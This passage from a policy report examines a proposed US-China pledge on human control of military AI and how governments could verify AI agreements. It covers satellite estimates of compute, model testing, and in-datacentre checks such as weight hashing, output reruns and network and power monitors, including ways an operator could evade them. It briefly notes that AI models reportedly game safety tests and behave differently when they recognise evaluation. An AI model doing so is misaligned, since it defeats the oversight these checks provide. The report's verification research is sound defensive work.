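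One reader finds no breach, because the captain authorised the system to defend the ship, knew what it could do and could have switched it off, and because a single missile is not a major operation. Another finds an obvious breach, because nobody decided to fire on a ship with people aboard, and killing 30 sailors of a nuclear-armed country is about as serious as an action short of war can be. If the destroyer had been Chinese, each government would probably have adopted the other's reading.

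### How the pledge compares with existing policy

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but not supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks too large or too fast for people to handle. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons. Bessent's first version has no exception for ship defence or cyber operations, so it would go well beyond the directive. His third version might not require the Pentagon to change anything.

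On nuclear weapons, American policy has gone further than the 2024 sentence. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision. "Informing" covers the warning systems in the last row of the table. A later administration can drop such a review, but Congress has put a related principle into law. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

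China has stated its position mostly in papers written for diplomats. The 2022 paper accepts highly autonomous weapons as long as they stay under human control and a person can suspend them at any time. A 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, warned that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. China has published much less about the orders its own forces follow, so outsiders can't tell how closely its practice matches these papers.

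AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. In September, however, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. The two remarks are compatible, but an army that believes AI is key on the battlefield will be under pressure to interpret human control loosely. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, saw the same tension over nuclear weapons in February. She called human control of them an important point of agreement, but noted signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

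Defence ministries can revise their policies quickly, sometimes without announcing it. The clause should therefore require each government to hand over the policy text in force on the day of signing and report any later changes.

### Narrower promises proposed by researchers

In September 2026, two members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security published proposals that avoid some of these ambiguities. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened the dialogue since 2019.

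Melanie Sisson, of Brookings, proposed that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack, and might have only minutes to decide how to respond.

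Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed explicit red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems, and further protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. They define autonomous weapons differently, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

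The American and Chinese proposals both define the forbidden act mainly by its target, so nobody has to decide whether an attack was "major". Most governments also know which of their operations target another country's nuclear command. The overlap between the proposals is encouraging, though AsiaOne found that neither government had publicly endorsed them.

Jiang also described a danger that no promise about "launching" an operation would cover. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on its networks. The other country's system classifies the response as an attack and retaliates, and the exchange escalates before any official understands it. Each step might be small, and each side might honestly call its own steps defensive. Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which would face the same difficulties as the two countries' existing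 hotlines. Requiring a person to approve any cyber operation against important infrastructure would also help, because it would stop the exchange from reaching power stations or hospitals without a human decision.

Lonergan, writing in November, explains why nuclear decisions are the most promising place to start. Both countries expect AI to improve their intelligence, targeting and command, and neither wants to give up that advantage to a rival. But they share a concern about AI's influence on decisions to use nuclear weapons. As a confidence-building measure, a pledge of human control is useful to the extent that it helps each side predict what the other's forces will do. An explanation of who has to approve which decisions would help much more than a bare sentence, which hardly helps at all.

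The SI Dialogue may be the wrong place for such explanations, because trade officials have led it. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share the subject. The presidents could announce the pledge through the SI Dialogue and leave the details to military officers and arms-control officials. They could also move the nuclear part to the new dialogue with Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal besides America's, but Moscow could then block that part.

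### Easy to promise, hard to check

Leaders want to command their own armed forces, so they give up almost nothing by promising that humans will decide when to go to war. Xi has a particular reason to promise this, because the Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling the army and, as Lonergan notes, Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the party's own security. The promise becomes a serious constraint only in fast combat, where waiting for a person to decide could lose a ship, and Bessent's third version does not cover those cases.

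Satellite photographs of a launcher can't show whether a person approved a strike, and a missile follows the same path whether an officer or a computer chose its target. Any proof would have to come from the records of a secret command system. Neither army is likely to open those records to the other, and if one did, its rival would still have to trust that nobody had altered them.

Even if an army allowed inspections, an inspector who saw officers approve every target would learn little about what the same unit would do in a war. Many weapons can have both a manual and an automatic mode, and a software update can add an automatic mode to a weapon that lacked one. Intelligence agencies might obtain an operating manual or overhear an exercise, but a government would rarely want to publish that kind of evidence.

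The wording can at least make a breach recognisable afterwards. In the destroyer case, investigators could establish that the captain had switched on the automatic mode, but they couldn't agree whether this broke the pledge. They would agree that there was a breach if the rule let automatic defences fire at missiles and drones but required a person to approve any shot at a crewed ship.

Naval officers may object to that rule because a captain facing a dozen attacking aircraft can't approve each shot in turn. The clause could therefore let a person approve a defined group of targets at once, such as all the aircraft in an attacking formation. This weakens the rule, since a group can be defined broadly, but navies would abandon a stricter rule once it caused them to lose ships in battle.

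### What an unverifiable pledge can still do

The pledge can shape doctrine, the principles by which an army trains and fights. Officers who write the rules for a new drone unit have to decide when its drones may fire, and a commander who wants to require human approval can argue for it more easily if the president has promised it. Procurement officials can ask manufacturers for a screen that shows the approving officer what the system has detected and its confidence level. The pledge will have these effects only if the defence ministries turn it into orders, because few of the people who write software requirements will learn of it from the Treasury secretary's mention on television.

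Agreed wording would also give officers from both countries something specific to discuss. After a dangerous encounter between drones, an American officer could ask when a person had approved the manoeuvre. The Chinese officer might refuse to answer, but without the pledge the question would sound like espionage or a lecture. The annual reviews under the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea worked partly because both navies could refer to a list of rules.

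The pledge would also make it harder for a government to excuse an attack by blaming software. If its drones sank a ship, it could no longer blame the software and express regret without admitting that it had broken the pledge. This would give the government a reason to keep such decisions under human control.

That also gives a government a reason to hide a genuine malfunction. If a Chinese drone lost contact with its operators and fired on an American aircraft, both countries would be safest if Beijing said so at once, but a pledge that treated every such admission as a breach would discourage it from doing so. The clause should therefore treat a promptly reported malfunction differently from a decision to let machines attack on their own, while still holding the government responsible for the damage. A government could falsely call a deliberate attack a malfunction, but it would find that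 excuse harder to use again, particularly if it had to explain what it had done to prevent another malfunction.

The opposite risk is that people overestimate what the pledge guarantees. An official could cite "human control" as proof that an AI warning system is safe, even if the only human involved would be a president with a few minutes to decide whether to believe its warning. The nuclear paragraph below therefore also covers the evidence on which a leader acts.

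### Sample wording

This clause is a political commitment, like the others. It leaves communication during a military incident to the armed forces' own crisis lines.

> 1. A person "approves" an attack only if that person knows the target and the likely effects, has the time and authority to refuse, and gives the order. A person may approve a defined group of targets at once. Switching on a system in advance is not approval, except as paragraph 5 allows.
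>
> 2. Only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons. No AI system will order their use or start a launch. If an AI system reports a nuclear attack, people will check the report against evidence from other sources before a leader acts on it.
>
> 3. A person must approve any attack, by cyber or other means, on the other country's nuclear command, communications or early-warning systems. This paragraph does not make such an attack acceptable.
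>
> 4. A person must also approve any attack on the other country's territory or on its crewed ships or aircraft, and any cyber operation intended to disrupt its energy, finance or healthcare systems. This applies to attacks of any size, and to armed forces, intelligence agencies and contractors.
>
> 5. Automatic defences may fire at incoming missiles and uncrewed craft once a commander has switched them on for a stated area and period. They will not fire at crewed ships or aircraft without approval under paragraph 4.
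>
> 6. AI systems may recommend targets or plans. The person who approves an attack will be able to see the main evidence for the recommendation.
>
> 7. Within 90 days, each government will give the other its current published policies on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command, or state that it has none. It will report any published change within 30 days. Officers from both countries will meet once a year to explain how they apply this clause.
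>
> 8. If a government learns that one of its systems has carried out an attack without the required approval, it will tell the other government immediately. It remains responsible for the damage. A malfunction is not a breach of this clause if the government reports it promptly and explains what it has done to prevent another.
>
> 9. This clause does not provide for inspections, and neither government will describe the other's compliance as verified.

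## Checking promises from outside, without access to the other side's computers

None of the four sample clauses gives either government a right to inspect anything. The first few nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow also relied entirely on "national technical means", meaning satellites, radar and other equipment for watching a country from a distance, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Satellites could count missiles, but they can't photograph an AI model because it is a file. A government therefore has to judge compliance from what the public versions of the other side's models can do, the buildings and power that AI needs, and what insiders reveal.

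### Testing models that anyone can obtain

Outside tests give the quickest evidence, especially about China, where most AI companies publish their models' weights, as Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after the model went online. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, calls for the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release.

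Fast tests leave wide margins of error. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which at 95 percent confidence is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent. The two institutes estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. A three-day deadline would probably leave time for even fewer tests.

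Broad comparisons also depend on the choice of measure. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the best American models. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models trailed by around 3 percent, the smallest gap on record. Both could be right, since months and percentages measure different things, but each side can quote the figure it prefers. A narrow question, such as whether a model will write a working attack when asked, is much more useful for checking a promise.

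A test covers only the version that the tester obtained. Other developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, by Luong's count, and nobody could test them all. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, so an outsider may not know which variants to test. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes this tendency in both countries. Beijing also has less to test, because the strongest American models are closed.

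### Published reports and filings

A safety report shows what a developer was willing to say in public. If the model is also public, outsiders can check the report against it, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the model is unreleased, they have only the developer's word. Omissions from a report are also informative, but they prove little, because the developer may have run a test without publishing the results.

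Permit filings and company accounts are often more specific. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these permits list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Company accounts help Beijing more than Washington. Five publicly listed American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. ByteDance, the largest user of data centres in China, occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity. It is private and files no public accounts, as *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) points out.

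### Estimating computing power

An estimate of a country's computing power can suggest how large a model the country could train and where unannounced work might be going on. It cannot by itself reveal a breach, because none of the sample clauses limits computing power. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match a site's performance.

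Satellite imagery is the best-developed method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts use each cooling unit's type, size and number of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove. They multiply that figure by the number of units to estimate how much power the computers could use, then divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server, to estimate how many chips the site could run.

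*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, so a foreign government watching the site would have had about 20 months' warning. Signs of operation included water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears around the fans, which showed that the blades were turning.

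The images could not show how full the buildings were. The cooling equipment on four of them implied 286 megawatts of computing, but Epoch AI reduced this by about a quarter because a report on the area had put rack occupancy at 76 percent. Anyone who wanted to mislead foreign analysts could therefore publish a false occupancy figure. Epoch AI also inferred the type of chip from Huawei's sales at the time.

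Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. It once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for the building's size. Missing sites are a bigger problem. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States.

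Small sites are the easiest to miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This conclusion relies on one analysis, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. These limits assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

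Electricity records could help identify data centres, which draw a steady load day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and the records belong to utilities in the other country. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that some kinds of training can be recognised using a meter outside the operator's control, but installing one requires access to the site or its power supply.

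Tracking chip shipments is another check, and it does not depend on the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though this does not show where the chips are. They expect further work to leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

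Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two estimates, one from indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal channels, and the other from reports about dealers inside China. The biggest unknown was the share of smuggling that anyone notices, which the report put between 10 and 80 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This mismatch in customs data is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries may record the same goods differently.

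Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and a count of shipments to China would not include those chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could set only rough bounds on how much they rent, because cloud companies do not publish the figures.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 36,000 to 141,000 (90 percent interval) | 4 |
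| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90 percent interval) | 5.5 |
| Foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies could be renting | None | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents (rough bounds) | 13 |
| Capacity of all data centres in China | Over 24 gigawatts, by Everlyn and colleagues' count | Published estimates vary widely | 15 |

Intelligence agencies have better satellites and access to private records, so they can presumably narrow these ranges. Still, judging from these figures, a government can probably be fairly confident in its estimate for a large building it has found, but much less confident in its estimate for a whole country.

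### Intelligence agencies

Spies and intercepted messages can reveal things that leave no public trace, such as an order to keep quiet about an incident. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that such intelligence gathering does not need the other side's cooperation. It adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

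Such evidence has no published error rate. An intercepted message may come from a boastful engineer, or a rival agency may have planted it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood analysts with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important.

A government may also be unable to use what it knows without revealing how it learned it. If Washington accused Beijing of hiding an incident and quoted an internal email, Beijing would learn whose email the Americans were reading. The incident clause partly avoids this problem by letting either government ask whether an AI system on the other's territory is causing harm, without explaining why it suspects this.

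Under the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile systems, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) borrows that wording for a far more ambitious AI treaty. A minimal agreement could use it too, but only to protect satellites and similar sensors, leaving both governments free to catch spies and block hackers.

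### Employees and independent researchers

Employees are the most likely to know about a hidden accident or a skipped test. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose protecting people who report breaches with asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They rate such programmes as highly feasible within a year.

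Relying on employees to report to the other government looks optimistic for these two countries. An engineer in Hangzhou who told an American official about an accident could face prosecution as a spy, and an offer of asylum wouldn't help if the engineer couldn't leave China. An American who told Beijing would also be in serious trouble. It would be more realistic for each government to protect employees who report to their own country's regulator, as the European Union does for people who report breaches of its AI Act. The other government would then depend on that regulator to pass the information on.

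Some information leaks anyway. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke in unusual detail about his company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's AI systems. It compares the claims with technical papers and supply-chain data. Governments should do the same with any leak, since the speaker may exaggerate even if the leak is authentic.

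Independent researchers know less than insiders but can show their evidence to anyone. A government that cites a test or a commercial satellite photograph exposes no secret source, and the other side can repeat the work if the method is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methodology, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that monitoring public research might work against rule-breakers who do not hide, but those are not the most worrying ones.

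### Models used only inside a company or government

The main thing outside checks miss is a model that a company or ministry uses for months without releasing it. Outsiders can't test the model, and its developer doesn't have to publish anything about it. Scher and Thiergart therefore judge that the abilities of secret internal systems are harder to monitor than those of released ones.

Satellites help little, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten could hold the 750 gigabytes of GLM-5.3's weights. Two standard eight-chip servers could run the model for a small group, while satellite detection becomes reliable only at sites more than 600 times that size. A ministry with thousands of users would need more servers, but they could fit inside an ordinary office building.

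Even when analysts find a site, they may not know who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers one of China's largest AI data centres, says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips there. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American think tank SCSP, counted 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. At least 88 of them had documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. Such ties make military use plausible, but they do not show which models the armed forces run or what they use them for.

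Outsiders usually learn about an internal model when its developer releases it or when something goes wrong. Few people would have heard of OpenAI's internal exercise, for example, without the intrusion into an Australian government health service. Under the sample clause on testing, each government would say whether its developers test models before using them internally, but the other government would have almost no way to check the answer.

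### What would reveal a breach of each clause

A government can't tell that an alert is missing until the incident comes out through the victim, a journalist, a leak or the company itself. Even then, it can't be sure that anyone broke the agreement, because the company may not have told its own government.

Nobody has measured what share of hidden AI incidents is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of chip smuggling is discovered, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If a quarter of hidden AI incidents were discovered too, then in the earlier illustration the chance of discovery would deter a government that stood to lose 60 by breaking the alert promise, but not one that stood to lose 6.

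A government might also report a safety test that nobody performed. Suppose it claims in its summary that a model completed 5 of 100 hacking tasks, but outsiders find that the same version completes 60 of the same tasks. Chance can't explain such a gap, but different prompts or tools might. The outsiders could fairly call the summary unreliable, but they wouldn't know whether the developer had skipped the test or done it badly. If the model is closed, they may not be able to run the comparison.

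Outsiders can see within hours that a developer has published a model's weights, and anyone can then test the model for dangerous abilities. It is harder for them to tell whether the developer waited 30 days after its own test, because they don't know when that test ended. They can estimate the delay if the developer offers a hosted version first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Theft of the weights may stay hidden until a gang uses or sells the model. For hosted services, researchers could apply for reduced safeguards with a thin explanation and see whether the company checks it, although one application is weak evidence of how the company handles thousands of others.

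One country can hardly observe whether humans control the other's military systems. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that states are reluctant to reveal the full scope of their military capabilities and that software easily evades monitoring. Each side can see whether the other hands over its policies on time and sends officers to the yearly meeting. A defector, an intercepted order or an inquiry might reveal whether a person approved a particular strike.

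The delays in the table are judgements, since no comparable agreement exists from which to measure them.

| Clause | Observable sign | Likely delay in detection | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | An incident becomes public without an alert | Days to years, or never | Whether the government knew about it |
| Testing, open-weight models | Outside results differ greatly from the official summary | Days to weeks after release | Whether the developer skipped the test, did it badly or used other settings |
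| Testing, closed models | Customers find obvious failures, or an employee leaks test records | Months, or never | The same, and which version the developer tested |
| Non-state actors, open release | The weights appear online | Hours to see the release, weeks to judge the danger | When the developer finished its test, and whether it then waited |
| Non-state actors, theft and hosted services | Criminals use or sell the model, or a company approves a suspicious applicant | Weeks to years, or never | How criminals got access, and whether the government knew of a theft |
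| Human control of military decisions | A policy document fails to arrive, or evidence emerges after an attack | 90 days for the document, years or never for an attack | Who approved the attack, and what that person knew |

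## Checking promises with instruments at data centres

An American company could give Beijing a summary of safety tests on one closed model, then serve its customers another with weaker safeguards. Tests from outside the data centre might raise suspicion but could not prove the switch. A check inside it could show which model had produced the answers. The arithmetic of such a check is simple, and researchers have built much of the software. It is harder to find a computer, and a building to put it in, that both governments trust.

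### Showing which model gave an answer

The check compares a sample of recorded answers with the answers the declared model gives when it is rerun on a trusted computer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes most parts of this check. The "operator" is the company or ministry that runs the model, and the "auditor" acts for the other government.

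1. The operator calculates a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the model's weights and gives it to the auditor. A hash is a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights.
2. While the model is in use, the operator logs every input and output, with the settings needed to repeat the run. It sends the auditor a hash of each log entry but keeps the entry itself.
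3. After the hashes arrive, the auditor picks some entries at random.
4. The operator sends those entries and the weights to a computer that both sides trust. The computer recalculates the hashes, which shows whether anyone has altered the files since step 1 or 2.
5. The computer runs the inputs through the declared model, compares the results with the logged outputs and tells the auditor only whether they match.

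The auditor has to choose which entries to check after the hashes arrive, because an operator who knew the choice beforehand could use the declared model only for those entries. The operator may also worry that a rival's auditor would pick the most interesting customers. To prevent this, each side can commit to a secret random number, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them to select the entries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coin-flip method for a related purpose.

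A hash identifies one exact file. Developers often serve a compressed copy of a model because it is cheaper to run, and that copy has a different hash, so they would have to declare every version. The hash also does not cover the filters and hidden instructions that surround a model. If a company claims that its service refuses to help with cyberattacks, the log and the rerun have to include those filters and instructions. Harack and colleagues suggest an "inference plan", which can list the model's hash along with the hardware, the permitted topics and the rules for different kinds of user.

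Rerunning an answer takes less computing than producing it did. A model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The trusted computer already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times as fast as generating them.

### Why honest runs can differ

Step 5 is not trivial, because a model can give different outputs for the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on one input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

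The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the chip is handling. A tiny difference in the result may change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

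Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by scoring each token of the operator's answer separately. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise, generated from a number called a seed, so that the answers vary. If the operator logs the seed, the trusted computer can recreate the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. Suppose its totals (score plus noise) are 8.31 for "river" and 8.30 for "stream", while the operator's answer has "stream". The gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, but a gap of 3 would suggest a different model or different settings, especially if similar gaps kept appearing.

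In tests, honest runs agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens. The method almost perfectly distinguished a heavily compressed copy of a model from the original after 300 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. An entirely different model would presumably be easier to catch. A second method, which compares the model's internal calculations instead of its words, needed only two tokens, but it requires the operator to record extra data during each run.

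The method did less well when the operator and the auditor used different hardware. With a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the method's standard version could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting, because ordinary differences between two kinds of Nvidia chip had about as large an effect. This hardly matters for the testing clause, since a slightly more random model is still the declared model. Missing a small change to the weights would matter if that change could remove a safeguard, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test that case.

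Newer work tries to eliminate the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs matched in every bit if the type of chip, the software version and a few other conditions stayed the same. Most of those conditions rarely change. The main exception is the number of requests handled together, which the operator can log as one extra number per step. A few programs for compressed models still gave varying results between runs, so an agreement would have to exclude them.

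The auditor may not need the same chips as the data centre either. Cankaya wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) likewise reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips without error. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) instead changes the calculation so that its main steps give identical results on three generations of chip.

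DeepSeek has released software for its V4 model that gives the same output however many requests a chip handles at once. According to Cankaya, the company reports little loss of speed, whereas an earlier American version slowed the model by about 20 percent. A Chinese developer has already built, for its own reasons, part of what an auditor would need. But all the tests of exact matching across chips used Nvidia hardware. Nobody has published a comparable result for Huawei's chips, which an agreement with China would also have to cover.

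### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that a fraction f of the logged outputs came from another model, and that a rerun always recognises such an output. A single random check misses the cheating with probability 1 − f. If the auditor makes n independent checks, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of outputs from another model | Checks for a 95 percent chance of detection | Checks for a 99 percent chance |
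|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 44 |
| 1 percent | about 300 | about 460 |
| 0.1 percent | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The formula does not depend on the size of the service. If two companies each secretly use another model for 1 percent of their answers, 300 checks are as effective for the one that gives 100 million answers a day as for the one that gives 1 million. An auditor who made ten checks a day would probably catch either company within a month.

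Sampling catches an operator who regularly uses the wrong model, but it will almost certainly miss one who does so 50 times a year (bottom row), and 50 answers might be enough to plan a cyberattack. Random checks are therefore a good way to confirm that a public service runs the model its developer tested, but not to rule out rare misuse.

Checks can also flag honest operators. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If that rate applied to every check, 300 checks on an honest operator would produce about three false alarms, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. The same number of checks would be equally likely to catch an operator who cheated 1 percent of the time.

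The auditor could make 3,000 checks and count the alarms instead. An honest operator would cause about 30 and the cheating one about 60, a gap too large to be chance. But because of the noise, the auditor would have to do ten times as much work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reports a false-alarm rate below 1 percent with a similar method. Exact reruns would be better still, since any mismatch would then need an explanation. That matters a great deal between these two governments, because a false accusation of cheating could end the agreement.

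### Outputs that nobody logged

The auditor samples from the log, so the check does not cover answers that the operator left out. A company could log its public service honestly while staff used another model through a separate connection. It could also run that model on machines it never declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into verifying what the operator declares and verifying that the operator has left nothing out. It proposes six "layers" of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat several. The last three depend on people and need little new technology, but a cheat could probably get around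 the first three until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

A network monitor would detect unlogged answers from a declared site. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one that sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside. It hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the auditor, who can later ask the operator to produce the matching data. If the operator can't show that a declared job produced a particular piece of traffic, something is wrong. The device also standardises the technical parts of each message and sends messages out on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot hide information in those parts or in the timing.

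In this design, each side supplies its own processors, and passive splitters in the optical cables give both sides a copy of the relevant signals. China can check that an American device sends only hashes, and the United States can check Chinese devices in the same way, without either having to trust a chip that the other made.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. They designed it for sites with 100,000 chips or more, but nobody has built it yet. The operator would have to keep all the traffic for as long as the agreement required, which for a chatbot means storing users' conversations.

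The monitor would not detect a secret calculation whose results stayed inside the building. It would also miss information sent out another way, so someone would have to check the building for other means of communication. An operator might also hide information in answers that look normal, which is easier while auditors have to accept small differences as rounding. Exact reruns would remove most of that opportunity, and the monitor would make those reruns more complete.

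Power measurements could reveal undeclared work on known machines. If a site uses enough electricity for 100 units of computing in a day but logs only 70, the auditor can ask about the other 30. The gap may have an innocent explanation, because chips often run inefficiently. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) treats it as an open question how tightly such measurements can limit hidden work.

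A November prototype analysed the pattern of the current instead of the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detector learned the current patterns of permitted work, defined as answering requests or sitting idle, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

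These are impressive results for one chip running one small model, but at the same rate of false alarms, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model while the auditor was making that recording, the detector could later miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor witness the recording, which brings a foreign official into the building. Kimpson did not test whether the sensor could distinguish one model from another when both were answering requests, which would be necessary for checking a deployment agreement.

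None of these instruments can monitor a machine that the auditor doesn't know about. As violations require less computing, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computers to be the first part of enforcement to fail. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that these focus more on controlling known sites than on finding unknown ones. The gap is especially wide for deployment, because the six layers are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months, while two ordinary servers can run one of the strongest open-weight models for a small group.

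### Why neither side trusts the other's chips

The chips could in principle report what they are running. A chip can hold a secret key from its manufacturer and use it to sign a statement of which software and model it has loaded, and the auditor then checks the signature. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. Harack and colleagues note that some leading AI chips already have these features, which might allow a quick start.

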